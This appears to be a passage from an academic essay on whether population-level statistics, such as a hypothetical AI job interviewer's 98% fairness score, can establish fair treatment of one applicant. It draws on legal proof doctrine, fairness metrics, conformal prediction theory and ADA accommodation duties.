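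Sarah Moss, in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) and later work, argues that legal proof requires knowledge. In a civil case, the court only has to know that the defendant is *probably* liable. To know this, it must rule out the possibilities that matter, and a market share does not rule out the possibility that this bus was one of the exceptions. Moss thinks that which possibilities matter is partly a moral question, since people often have a duty to remember that the person in front of them may not fit the statistics. The argument about choosing a legal system for one's children also counts against her view. If requiring knowledge led courts to convict more innocent people, its defenders would have to explain what those people got in return.

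### Some burglary or this one

Suppose that people with a previous conviction commit 80% of the burglaries in an area but make up only 1% of its population. Learning that a suspect has a conviction then seems to multiply the odds of his guilt by about 80. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) argue in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* that this inference confuses two hypotheses. The figures support the generic hypothesis that the suspect commits a burglary at some time or other. A court has to decide the specific hypothesis that he committed this burglary, and the factor of 80 applies to that hypothesis only under certain conditions.

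The paper illustrates this with four kinds of burglary, each a quarter of the total. Former offenders commit 40% of daytime and 70% of nighttime burglaries in wealthy areas, and 90% of daytime and 95% of nighttime burglaries in poor areas, for an average of about 74%. If the burglary on trial was in a wealthy area by day, the right figure is 40%. The average would apply to this case if the rate were about the same for every kind of burglary, or if this kind were typical, but either assumption needs evidence.

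The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Di Bello and his co-authors draw, which is that a profile is little or no evidence of guilt in the particular case. The 40% figure is still 40 times the share of former offenders in the population. Their argument shows that the strength of the evidence is uncertain and may be far below what the average suggests, but it does not show that the evidence is worthless.

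Their distinction helps explain why people accept group statistics in some settings. A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial is assessing the risk of any future offense, so generic evidence suits the question. The distinction also avoids the mistake of demanding evidence that fits only one person. A witness's report that a young man ran from the house fits many people, but it is connected to this burglary, whereas a table showing that young men commit more burglaries is not.

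*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, an earlier paper by the same authors (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024), examines a related distinction between predictive and diagnostic evidence. Predictive evidence, such as a violent childhood, makes an outcome more likely, while diagnostic evidence, such as a fingerprint, results from it. Courts are more comfortable with diagnostic evidence, but Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi don't think courts should accept only that kind. A motive is predictive, and diagnostic evidence can be unfair. In one of their examples, witnesses always tell the truth but are willing to testify only against Black defendants.

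The 2024 paper also shows why equal error rates do not prove that a decision-maker treated individuals fairly. A biased jury might wrongly convict 10 of 100 innocent white defendants and 20 of 100 innocent Black defendants who face similar evidence. Biased prosecutors might also bring another 100 innocent Black people to trial on evidence so flimsy that the jury acquits them all. The false conviction rate for Black defendants would then be 20 in 200, the same 10% as for white defendants, even though the jury would have treated many of those 20 differently had they been white.

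Di Bello and colleagues therefore compare what happens when only the person's group changes:

*P*(convicted | do(*A* = 1), do(innocent)) = *P*(convicted | do(*A* = 0), do(innocent))

Here *A* is the person's group, and "do" means setting a fact by intervention, instead of observing it, while leaving the rest of the causal model unchanged. The biased jury fails this test. The test still concerns probabilities, but it comes closer to the complaint a particular defendant would make.

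### From a multiplied risk to one claimant

Courts do sometimes accept an inference from a group to an individual. When someone sues over an illness that a chemical or drug may have caused, usually no one witnessed the cause. Sridharan describes how claimants instead prove that the substance raises the risk of the disease and that it probably caused their own case. In *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court imagined a condition that affects six in 1,000 people who never took a drug. If nine in 1,000 users have it, the drug accounts for only three of those nine cases. If more than 12 in 1,000 users have it, the drug accounts for more than half of their cases.

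Suppose the figure for users is 15 in 1,000, or 2.5 times the normal risk. Six of the 15 cases would have occurred anyway, and the drug accounts for the other nine:

(15 − 6) ÷ 15 = (2.5 − 1) ÷ 2.5 = 60%

We can conclude that there is a 60% chance the drug caused a claimant's condition only if several things are true. The drug, rather than some habit that users share, must be the reason for the difference between users and non-users. The studies must have measured the risk accurately, in people who took similar doses for similar periods. The drug must not have given the condition early to people who would have developed it later, because the calculation would count those cases as ones that would have happened anyway. It also must not have protected some people while harming others, because then fewer than six of the 15 cases would have occurred without it. Finally, the claimant must resemble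 the users in the studies in every respect that affects either the normal risk or the increase.

The last assumption is the hardest to check. Suppose half of the 1,000 users carry a gene that makes the drug dangerous to them, and the drug has no effect on the rest. Without the drug, each half would have three cases. With it, the carriers have 12 and the others still have three, so the total is 15 as before. The drug accounts for nine of the carriers' 12 cases, or 75%, and for none of the non-carriers' cases. The average of 60% is correct for the whole group but wrong for anyone who knows whether she carries the gene.

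To establish what caused a particular claimant's illness, a doctor usually rules out the other plausible causes. A man who worked with asbestos and has lung cancer will have a harder case if he also smoked heavily. Sridharan argues that this process is also statistical, because the doctor shows only that the other causes are unlikely and would say the same even if one of them had caused the illness. If so, Thomson, Enoch and Smith would have to reject evidence that courts routinely accept. Sridharan tentatively suggests that the cases differ because an expert testifies directly that the product was the probable cause, whereas in the bus case the jury has to infer the cause from a market share.

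This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks courts never rely on group statistics. But the doctor does more than Sridharan's description suggests. By asking whether this man smoked, and for how long, the doctor learns facts about him that no study contains, and those facts determine which studies apply.

### Which group?

The gene example is a case of the reference class problem. Every person belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency, and the frequencies don't show which group to use. When the AI interviewer's failures are clustered, it serves 98% of all applicants but none of those who use screen readers. The blind applicant belongs to both groups. She may also be an experienced accountant who was interviewed on a Tuesday, and each of those groups has its own success rate. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve the problem, because a detailed enough description fits only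 her, which leaves no group frequency to use.

Enoch and colleagues set this problem aside because it also affects witnesses. A witness who is right 70% of the time overall may be right 90% of the time in daylight and 50% at night. The point is fair, but a court can ask the witness how dark it was.

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court considered whether statistics about a group could prove a claim about one of its members. Georgia had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. He relied on a study by David Baldus and colleagues of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. Courts had imposed a death sentence in 11% of the cases with a white victim and 1% of those with a Black victim. After adjusting for 39 nonracial factors, the researchers found that defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to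 receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people.

The Court assumed that the study was statistically valid and still ruled against McCleskey, by five votes to four. It held that he had to prove that the decision-makers in *his* case had acted with a discriminatory purpose to show a denial of equal protection. It acknowledged that it had accepted statistics as proof of intent in cases about employment and jury selection. But a different jury decides each capital case, weighing many facts about the defendant and the crime, so the majority would not infer one jury's motives from what other juries had done.

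Justice Brennan, in dissent, used the calculation that courts apply to drug-injury claims. Among cases about as serious as McCleskey's, juries had imposed death in 34% of those with white victims and 14% of those with Black victims. He calculated that 20 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death for killing white people, about 59%, would have been spared a death sentence had the victim been Black. That percentage would meet the "more likely than not" standard in a claim for lung damage. McCleskey could not show whether he was one of the 59%, and Georgia executed him in 1991.

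As in *Wal-Mart*, the majority's reasoning depends on many people having decided independently, and it would be much weaker if a single program had recommended all the sentences. Yet the case also shows that demanding individualized evidence can harm a person who has no way to get it.

### What follows for a certificate

Thomson, Smith and the others wrote mainly about verdicts, so applying their accounts to certificates means extending them. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) come closest to doing this in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*. They examine software that prosecutors use as evidence, such as programs that compare a defendant's DNA with a mixed sample from a crime scene. They write that validation studies support claims about distributions of cases, not about single cases. A program that was always right on 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong on the other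 1% would be certain to fail a defendant whose sample belonged to the 1%. The same is true of the interviewer with clustered failures.

Group statistics fall short most clearly on sensitivity. If the system had failed Dana, one of the 9,800 applicants it treated fairly, and every other interview had gone as before, its score would have fallen from 98% to 97.99%. A regulator that required 97% would still have certified it. If Dana had applied after the test, her treatment would not have affected the score at all. So anyone who relies on the certificate to conclude that the system treated Dana fairly would have reached the same conclusion if it had failed her.

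That calculation assumes that Dana's failure would have been an isolated one. Suppose instead that she uses a screen reader and that the failures are scattered, so that 196 of the 200 screen-reader users got a fair assessment. If the page had not worked with Dana's software, it would have failed the other users too. The number of fair assessments would have dropped to 9,604, and the regulator would have refused a certificate at 96.04%. But if only 50 applicants had used the software, 49 of whom got a fair assessment, the same fault would have lowered the score only to 97.51%, and the system would have passed. The cause of one person's failure therefore blocks a certificate only if it affects enough of the people tested, so certification gives the least protection to someone with an unusual combination of needs.

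Thomson's account supports a similar conclusion for a different reason. A well-designed interviewer gives good interviews both in the test and afterwards, so the score has a causal connection with what will happen to the next applicant, like the workforce statistics in her discrimination case. But the connection covers only what the test exercised. Thomson says that Mrs. Smith's testimony is individualized evidence that a *taxi* caused her accident but not that a *red* taxi did, because nothing about the color explains what she saw. Similarly, a high score among sighted applicants is good evidence that the system can conduct an interview, but not that a blind applicant can take one.

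Thomson's point about reliance also applies to certificates, since other people act on them. Alfred's mistake was to say "I know" when he knew only the odds. A certifier makes the same mistake if it uses a 98% score to declare that an interviewer "meets the employer's duties to disabled applicants". The consequences are worse, because Bert chose to trust Alfred, whereas here the employer relies on the certificate and an applicant bears the loss. The certifier can avoid the mistake by making a weaker claim, such as that the interviewer "assesses at least 97% of applicants fairly".

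Smith asks whether a failure would be surprising given the evidence. People who rely on a score of 98% should expect about two failures in every 100 interviews, so they have nothing to explain when the system fails Dana. If an engineer had run the interview that morning with Dana's version of the software and seen every question load, a failure that afternoon would need an explanation, perhaps an update since the test or a fault in her connection. Moss's requirement leads to a similar result. An employer who knows that Dana uses a screen reader can't ignore the possibility that she is an exception, and a test on other people's software doesn't rule that out.

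The distinction Di Bello and colleagues draw explains why a score can be enough for a regulator but not for Dana. The regulator faces a generic question, whether to allow the interviewer on the market, which is like a judge's question about the risk of reoffending. Dana's complaint is about what happened at ten o'clock on Tuesday. Enoch and colleagues also accept that statistics may raise no suspicion when people use them to allocate resources or take precautions.

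### Blaming a defendant and clearing a system

The argument so far overlooks that a court in the bus and prison cases would use the statistic to blame someone, while a certificate uses it to clear a system. Most people find the second use less troubling. If only one of the 100 prisoners had attacked the guard, nobody would object to releasing a man because he was 99% likely to be innocent. Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, therefore treat incriminating and exonerating statistics as separate categories.

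The prisoner goes free because the prosecution has the burden of proof. But a certifier makes a positive claim that it wants others to act on, so it needs grounds for that claim, as a prosecutor does. Clearing the system can also harm people. When an employer answers Dana's complaint by citing the system's score, it uses what happened in other people's interviews to decide a question about hers. This puts her in the same position as the bus company, although here the statistic is used to clear the system.

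The incentive argument is stronger here than in court. John had no reason to buy a ticket if the figures would clear him whatever he did. Similarly, an employer whose certificate counted as a complete defense would have no legal reason to answer Dana when she reported a frozen page, because the score was settled before she applied. Gardiner objected that people who commit no crime usually face no trial, so they still have a reason to obey the law. An employer that can expect to win at trial anyway lacks that reason. It might still worry about its reputation or the next round of testing, but one more failure would hardly affect either.

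Some differences favor certification. *People are not coins* (2022) distinguishes statistics drawn from other people from statistics about the individual concerned. A system's score is its own record, so its developer can't complain, as Blue could, that it is being judged by what others have done. But Enoch and colleagues observe that evidence of a person's character is a kind of statistic about that one person, and that it can still seem too remote from the particular act. A good record removes the developer's grievance but not Dana's. Certifiers also have an option that courts lack, which is to publish the rate without making a finding about anyone. Ross notes that individuals can hold hedged beliefs, such as that someone is probably guilty, while a court has to find for one side or the other.

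Requiring evidence about the individual can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, as it did in *McCleskey*. *Causality and Association* (2007) observes that a statistical viewpoint will often help the defendant more, because the burden of proof is supposed to fall on the plaintiff. Rejecting the employer's 98% score would not help Dana much if she still had to prove what went wrong in her interview and the employer had the only recording.

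## The case for finer measurement, and its mathematical limits

If all 200 of an AI interviewer's failures fall on screen-reader users, reporting their score separately reveals the problem, because the 98% average splits into 0% for them and 100% for everyone else. Supporters of finer measurement think this works in general. They argue that an average misleads only when it mixes people whom the system treats differently, so evaluators should keep dividing the population until the people in each group fare about equally well. A rate for people in exactly Dana's situation would then be as informative about Dana as most witnesses are, so it would hardly matter that it was a statistic.

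Much of the technical research on fairness follows this plan, and it works well for large groups that someone has thought to record. It has problems with small groups, and better engineering of the tests won't remove all of them because some are mathematical.

### Splitting the score

In subgroup reporting, an evaluator records attributes such as sex, age and disability alongside each result, computes a rate for each group, and compares the rates. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) describes two common standards. One requires the lower rate of favorable outcomes to be at least 80% of the higher, and the other allows the two rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points.

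The evaluator must also choose which rate to compare, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) describe the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated Black people as higher risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. COMPAS's developer replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both claims can be true, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, equally predictive scores generally produce unequal error rates.

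Comparing one attribute at a time can also miss a problem entirely. Suppose 10,000 applicants divide evenly by sex and by age, with 2,500 people in each combination, and the interviewer assesses these shares of them unfairly:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Women | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Everyone | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Failure rates do not differ by sex or by age, yet all 200 failures fall on younger men and older women. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to secure a result. Their remedy, as Grazioso and colleagues describe it, is to require similar rates in every subgroup that a large class of rules can define, such as all combinations of the recorded attributes.

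### Predictions that are right in every group

Multicalibration applies the same idea to systems that predict probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual rates, so that 70% of the applicants it rates at 70% would do the job well. A calibrated predictor can still be wrong about particular groups. Suppose the interviewer gives 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants a 70% chance, including all 200 who use screen readers, and 700 of the 1,000 would do well. Those 700 could consist of 180 screen-reader users and 520 of the other 800. The true rates are then 90% and 65%, so the interviewer underrates screen-reader users by 20 points on average, even though its 70% figure is correct for the 1,000 as a whole.

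A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated within every group on a long list, and the groups may overlap. One way to build one is to find a group and a predicted value where the predictions are off, shift the predictions for those people, and repeat. Each correction makes the predictions more accurate overall, so the process eventually stops.

Multicalibration takes more data than ordinary calibration. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), the number of cases needed for ordinary calibration grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error the evaluator will tolerate. For multicalibration it grows as 1/ε³ in the worst case, ignoring factors that grow much more slowly. Halving the tolerated error therefore takes eight times as many cases instead of four. Adding groups has a smaller effect, because the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

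Adding groups requires little extra data, but each group's error counts in proportion to the group's size. Screen-reader users are 2% of the applicants, so underrating them by 20 points contributes only 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 to the error. An evaluator who tolerates an error of 0.01 would pass this interviewer. To ensure that no interviewer underrates these applicants by more than five points on average, the evaluator would have to reduce the tolerance to 0.001, which by the 1/ε³ rule could take 1,000 times as much data. Kearns and colleagues also weight their comparisons by subgroup size, because rates for very small groups are unreliable.

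Hiring predictions are also hard to check in practice, because an employer learns how well someone does the job only by hiring that person. If the interviewer rejects every screen-reader user, the employer will never collect the data that would show the interviewer had misjudged them.

### Similar people, similar treatment

Individual fairness drops the groups and compares people directly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a system should treat similar individuals similarly. For any two applicants *x* and *y*, the requirement is

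difference in treatment (*x*, *y*) ≤ distance (*x*, *y*)

If two applicants are 0.05 apart on some scale of relevant differences, their chances of an offer may differ by at most five percentage points. This rule is much closer to a duty owed to one person, because an applicant could complain that the system treated her worse than someone just like her, regardless of how her group fared.

The result then depends on the scale. Grazioso and colleagues point out that Dwork and her co-authors regarded it as the crux of the approach and left it for others to supply. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had made a similar observation about the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, which is empty until someone settles which likenesses matter. In the recordings of the interviews, a blind applicant whose page froze looks much like a sighted one who had nothing to say. A scale based on the recordings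 would put the two close together and *require* the system to mark both down. Basing the scale on ability would put them far apart, but an employer who could already measure ability that well would not need the interview.

A duty to accommodate makes the choice even harder. An employer should treat a deaf applicant and a blind applicant with the same skills as alike when deciding whom to hire, but as different when deciding how to interview them. The employer therefore needs at least two scales of similarity, and the one for interviewing has to cover every difference that could affect how someone takes an interview.

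People would probably not agree on either. Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without expertise in AI to assess the fairness of a credit-rating system, using a dataset of 1,000 people with 20 recorded features each. The participants chose which features mattered, how to measure fairness for each one, and how much unfairness to accept. They chose many features beyond those that discrimination law protects, used different measures for different features, and set limits that varied but were generally stricter than those experts usually set. Some wanted to design their own measures. The study was small and did not ask anyone to construct a scale of similarity, but if 26 people differ this much about which features matter in a familiar decision, agreement on a scale for job interviews seems unlikely soon.

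### Three hundred clean cases

Even when everyone agrees on the groups, evaluators need enough people in each. If only a few applicants from a group take the interview and every interview goes well, the failure rate for that group could still be high.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent interviews all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

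*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean interviews, then, an evaluator can say only that the failure rate is probably under about 1%. Getting below 0.1% takes 3,000. If all 200 screen-reader users had got a fair interview, the limit for them would be 1.5%. For a group of ten, the exact formula gives 26%, and for a single applicant it gives 95%, which is next to no information.

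Analyzing the same count differently will not improve these figures much. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), a paper on programs that check the reasoning of language models, notes that the test behind this limit is the most powerful for a count of errors, apart from tests that add their own randomness. Two other methods did no better in any of 21 comparisons. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, so interviewing the same ten people 30 times each does not count as interviewing 300 people.

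The number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no fact used to define them. Ten facts about an applicant, such as whether she uses a screen reader, has a stammer or is interviewing on a phone, produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If 10,000 applicants were spread evenly, each combination would have fewer than ten, so even with no failures observed, the 95% upper confidence limit on each group's failure rate would be about 26%. Twenty facts produce more than a million combinations, most of which would contain none of the 10,000 applicants.

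Testing many groups also increases the chance that at least one limit is wrong by luck. To be 95% confident that all 1,024 limits hold, an evaluator can divide the permitted 5% error among them, which changes the rule from about 3/*n* to about 10/*n*. Showing a failure rate under 1% in every combination would then take roughly 1,000 interviews without a failure in each, or about a million in total.

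*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that fixed thresholds flag differences in small intersectional groups that are mostly noise and miss substantial differences in larger ones. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest difference an audit could detect in a group of a given size. Groups below some size fall in a "no-power zone", where the data cannot show unfairness even if it exists. An auditor who finds no difference in such a group should report that the group is too small to judge, and readers should not treat the result as a pass.

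Evaluators can recruit 300 people who use a particular screen reader, or simulate users with chosen characteristics, instead of waiting for rare applicants to turn up. This works well for any group that someone has thought of, but it doesn't help with combinations of characteristics that nobody has listed, and applicants keep arriving with those.

### A promise for each person

The difficulty so far has been the resources that finer measurement requires. Statisticians who study prediction have also proved that a certain kind of guarantee is impossible with any amount of resources. Their theorem concerns the difference between a guarantee that holds on average and one that holds for each person.

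*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the example of a doctor who gives a patient a range for how far a drug will lower her blood pressure, and wants the range to be right 90% of the time. A method called conformal prediction can achieve this with any predictive model, however poor. In its simplest version, the doctor takes 99 past patients who were not in the model's training data, computes how far off the model was for each, and ranks these errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for the new patient, the doctor tells her to expect a fall of between 6 and 18 mmHg. Provided she comes from the same population as the others, the model's error for her is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore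 has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range is correct.

This is a marginal guarantee, meaning it holds on average over a population. It can hold even if the ranges are right for every patient in nine-tenths of the population and for none in the remaining tenth. Barber and colleagues imagine a clinic where the ranges are right 95% of the time overall but never for anyone under 25, and remark that a patient "is not comforted" by other people's accurate predictions. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, makes the same complaint about a method with an advertised error rate of 5% that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Vovk thinks neither sex would be happy to call 5% the probability of error.

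A patient would prefer a conditional guarantee, which holds for each set of circumstances. In symbols, with *Y* for the outcome, *X* for everything the doctor knows about the patient and *C*(*X*) for the range, the two promises are

marginal: *P*(*Y* is in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 90%

conditional: *P*(*Y* is in *C*(*X*), given *X* = *x*) ≥ 90%, for almost every *x*

In 2012, Vovk proved that no useful method can keep the second promise for every possible population, as did Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. A method that kept it would have to give ranges of infinite expected length to almost every patient whose exact combination of characteristics has no chance of recurring. A range that includes every possible change in blood pressure is always correct, but it gives the patient no information. When the outcome is pass or fail, Vovk's version implies that each answer must be in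 the prediction at least 90% of the time, so the method would have to answer "either" at least 80% of the time.

The data contain nobody exactly like this patient, so they cannot rule out a population in which people exactly like her respond completely differently. A guarantee that has to hold in every conceivable population must hold in that one too.

To certify an interviewer, an evaluator would rather estimate each applicant's risk of an unfair interview than predict whether the interview will be unfair, but *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows that estimating the risk is no easier. Suppose every applicant has the same 2% chance of an unfair interview, and the evaluator wants a 95% confidence interval for one applicant's chance without assuming anything about the population. By Barber's formula, such intervals must be at least 20 percentage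 points wide on average, however many applicants are tested. With 10,000 applicants, the interval for the overall rate extends only about 0.3 points either side of the estimate.

A 2% failure rate can be scattered, with everyone facing a 2% risk, or clustered, with failure certain for 2% of people. An evaluator can't distinguish the two if each person takes the test once, no two people are alike, and the failures follow no pattern the evaluator can recognize. A valid interval for one applicant's risk therefore has to allow for both.

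### What weaker promises remain

The theorem holds only under its conditions. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) explains that a statistical guarantee cannot hold for each individual, work with a limited amount of data, and require no assumptions about the population all at once. Partly relaxing any one of these requirements makes some guarantee possible.

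One way around this result is to describe people coarsely enough that the same description recurs. Vovk notes that the result does not apply to a combination of facts with a real chance of coming up again, because the evaluator can then use only the cases that match it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) confirms that with finitely many combinations, the intervals for each one narrow as the data grow. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that narrow intervals are possible if the number of combinations is well below the square of the sample size, and impossible if it is well above. For 10,000 interviews the square is 100 million, but 27 evenly split yes-or-no facts already give 134 million combinations. Lee and Barber add that most combinations are so rare in real data that the effective number is much smaller. However, that smaller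 number leaves out the rarest combinations, and a person with unusual needs may well have one of them.

Another option is to limit the promise to groups above a certain size. An interviewer that fails at most 0.04% of all applicants cannot fail more than 2% of any group that makes up at least 2% of applicants, even if every failure lands in that group. By the 3/*n* rule, 7,500 interviews without a failure would be enough to support this. A very good average therefore protects every sizable group, including ones nobody has listed, which counts in favor of aggregate scores. Barber and colleagues proved that, for prediction ranges, essentially no method covers every possible group of a given size better than demanding a much stricter average. As the groups shrink toward one person, the required average approaches perfection.

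Evaluators can do better if they name the groups in advance. Lei and Wasserman divide the population into cells and guarantee the stated rate within each. Gibbs and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups. The guarantee then covers an older blind woman as an older applicant, as a blind applicant and as a woman, but not necessarily as all three at once unless that combination is also listed as a group. The simpler version of Gibbs and colleagues' method gives every group at least the promised 90%, and exceeds it by no more than the number of groups divided by roughly the number of test cases in the group concerned. With five groups and 200 cases from screen-reader users, the true rate for those users is between 90% and 92.5%. With 50 groups, the upper limit passes 100%, so it no longer rules out ranges too wide to be useful.

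An evaluator could also promise accuracy among people similar to the applicant. Barber and colleagues show that this is feasible when the records contain few attributes relative to the number of cases, but such a promise again raises the question of who decides what counts as similar.

Some guarantees cover most people without identifying which ones. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, derives one from the average alone. If the average failure rate is at most α, then for any fraction δ, at least 1 − δ of people have a success rate of at least 1 − α/δ. With an average failure rate of 2%, at least 90% of applicants have at least an 80% chance of a fair interview, and at least 96% have at least a 50% chance. At δ = 2%, the guaranteed chance falls to zero, and 200 applicants in 10,000 could have no chance of a fair interview.

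Colombo also suggests reporting how much the success rate varies from person to person. This variance is zero when everyone has the same 2% risk of failure, and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 when 2% of people always fail and the rest always succeed, so it distinguishes two systems with the same average. To estimate it, Colombo compares each case with its nearest neighbors in the data. If the data don't record who uses a screen reader, these comparisons will mix people who use one with people who don't, and the estimated variance may be too small.

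The last way around these limits is to make assumptions. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, point out that the textbook intervals of linear regression hold for each individual if the outcome is a linear function of the recorded facts plus normally distributed noise. Few people would assume that of a job interview, but engineers often know something more useful. If whether a page loads depends only on the browser and the version of the screen reader, one careful test of each pairing shows whether the page will load for everyone who uses that pairing. Without that knowledge of how the page works, thousands of extra cases could not show this. The result covers only whether the page loads, not the conversation that follows.

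### Equal scores and different people

Even with all the data they wanted about every group, evaluators would face another obstacle, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Developers can usually build many versions of a system that perform equally well but give different answers in particular cases. The versions may differ only in the random numbers used to start training or in the order of the training examples.

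Two versions of an AI interviewer that each misjudge 2% of applicants can disagree about as many as 4% of them, or 400 people in 10,000, if their mistakes don't overlap. With ten such versions, up to 2,000 people could be misjudged by at least one. The versions can also have the same accuracy in every subgroup. One may misjudge four of the 200 screen-reader users and another may misjudge a different four, so both are 98% accurate for that group. If Dana is among the first four, her result depended on which version the company happened to install, and no table of group rates could have given the company a reason to choose the other one.

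Colombo's experiments contain a mild case of this. Colombo applied several conformal methods to the same data, each meant to produce ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time, and repeated the comparison over ten random splits. On a dataset about airfoil noise, one method's ranges were right 94.7% of the time and another's 95.1%, a difference well within the variation between splits. But the first method's ranges averaged 21.0 units wide, about 50% wider than the second's 14.2. Anyone choosing by coverage alone would have considered the two methods interchangeable. The comparison shows that two methods can agree on the rate they were built to achieve and still answer the same cases quite differently. Because the outcomes are sound levels and not decisions about people, it doesn't measure how often the choice of version would change an applicant's outcome.

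Multiplicity can be useful. If several versions score equally well overall, a company can pick the one that does best for the groups it has been neglecting without losing accuracy. It can also run several versions and send the applicants on whom they disagree to a human. That would catch some of the people whose results depended on which version was used, but not those whom every version misjudges for the same reason, for example because none of them can make a page work with a screen reader.

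### Which duties this can check

Finer measurement suits duties that concern groups. Disparate impact, where a neutral rule puts a group at an unlawful disadvantage, usually appears as a difference between group rates, and a few hundred cases from each group will often reveal a large difference. Evaluators can also easily check whether a developer has met its obligation to make its page work with the common screen readers, since they can identify and recruit users of each program and test the page with them. And an employer can use a poor rate for one group to see where individuals are likely to have trouble. If one applicant in ten who uses speech-recognition software gets cut off, the employer should have someone ready to help the next one.

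Dana's claim depends on facts that may not be in any dataset. Evaluators can group people only by the facts they have recorded. The fact that matters in her interview may be that she has a tremor as well as low vision, or that a new medicine makes her slow to answer in the mornings. The company might learn this when she mentions it, long after the evaluation.

Even if a conditional guarantee were mathematically possible, it would not ensure that Dana's own interview went right. A 98% guarantee for someone in exactly her circumstances would still let about two in every 100 such interviews go wrong.

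## What the duty demands and what the law accepts as proof

If two in every 100 interviews like Dana's go wrong, whether the employer has wronged those two applicants depends on what it owed them. It might have owed each applicant an interview that worked, a sensible effort to make the interviews work, or a look at the applicant's circumstances before deciding anything. People disagree about certificates partly because they have different duties in mind. Those who find population evidence sufficient are usually thinking of a duty to manage risks, and people who find it irrelevant tend to imagine a promise to one person.

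### Results, care and individual assessment

A duty of result requires someone to bring about a particular outcome. A borrower who tries hard to repay a loan but fails has still breached this duty. A duty of reasonable care requires only the precautions a sensible person would take, so a surgeon who operates competently does not breach it if the patient dies. French lawyers make much the same distinction between obligations of result and obligations of means. A duty of individual assessment requires a decision-maker to look at a person's own circumstances before deciding. It concerns procedure, so a parole board that refuses to read a prisoner's file breaches it even if it reaches the right decision.

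Some of the three can be present in an interview without the others. Suppose Dana's page freezes and she reports it. If nobody reads her message but the page recovers and she finishes, she gets the result, although no one assessed what she needed. If a recruiter calls at once, asks what would help and arranges a telephone interview, and then a storm cuts the line, the employer has taken care and assessed her situation, but she still has no interview. If the employer sends everyone who complains a link to a large-print version, it has responded to Dana without assessing what she needs.

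| Duty | What would show that the employer met it for Dana | What a score over many applicants adds |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A record showing that she could take the interview | How likely it was that she could |
| Reasonable care | What the employer knew, tested and fixed beforehand, and how it handled her report | Evidence of the risks it could have foreseen |
| Individual assessment | A record that someone considered her circumstances before the decision | How often the employer does this for applicants |

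Population evidence is most useful for a duty of care, because people foresee risks largely by knowing how often things go wrong. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Someone who leaves out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that testing the interview page with common screen readers costs $3,000, that there is a 5% chance the page doesn't work with them, and that a failure would cost each of 200 applicants an opportunity worth $2,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × $400,000 = $20,000, so skipping the test is careless. But if only one applicant has a certain combination of needs, the expected loss is 0.05 × $2,000 = $100, and a $3,000 test for that combination is not worth its cost. Under a pure duty of care,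 an employer has to do less in advance for people whose needs are rare.

### What the Americans with Disabilities Act requires

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main US law on disability discrimination, departs from this arithmetic. Its accommodation provision comes close to a duty of result. An employer must reasonably accommodate a qualified applicant's known limitations unless doing so would cause undue hardship, which the statute defines as significant difficulty or expense, given factors such as the employer's size and resources. If a recruiter's time for a separate interview with Dana costs $3,000, the employer has to ask whether it can bear that cost. Some judges have also compared an accommodation's cost with its benefit, but the employer can't refuse merely because nobody else needs the change.

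The word "known" limits the duty, since an employer can't accommodate a need it has no way of knowing about. But applicants don't have to use legal language. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), they only have to say that a medical condition may make a test difficult. Telling the software vendor can also count as telling the employer, and the employer would probably be responsible even if the vendor never passed the message on. The agency did not address whether telling the software itself counts, which matters when an applicant speaks only to an AI interviewer.

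Once an applicant asks for an accommodation, the employer may have to discuss her needs with her to find a suitable one. Federal regulations describe this as an informal, interactive process. California's employment statute makes it a separate violation not to engage in such a process in good faith, which brings the statute closer to a duty of individual assessment.

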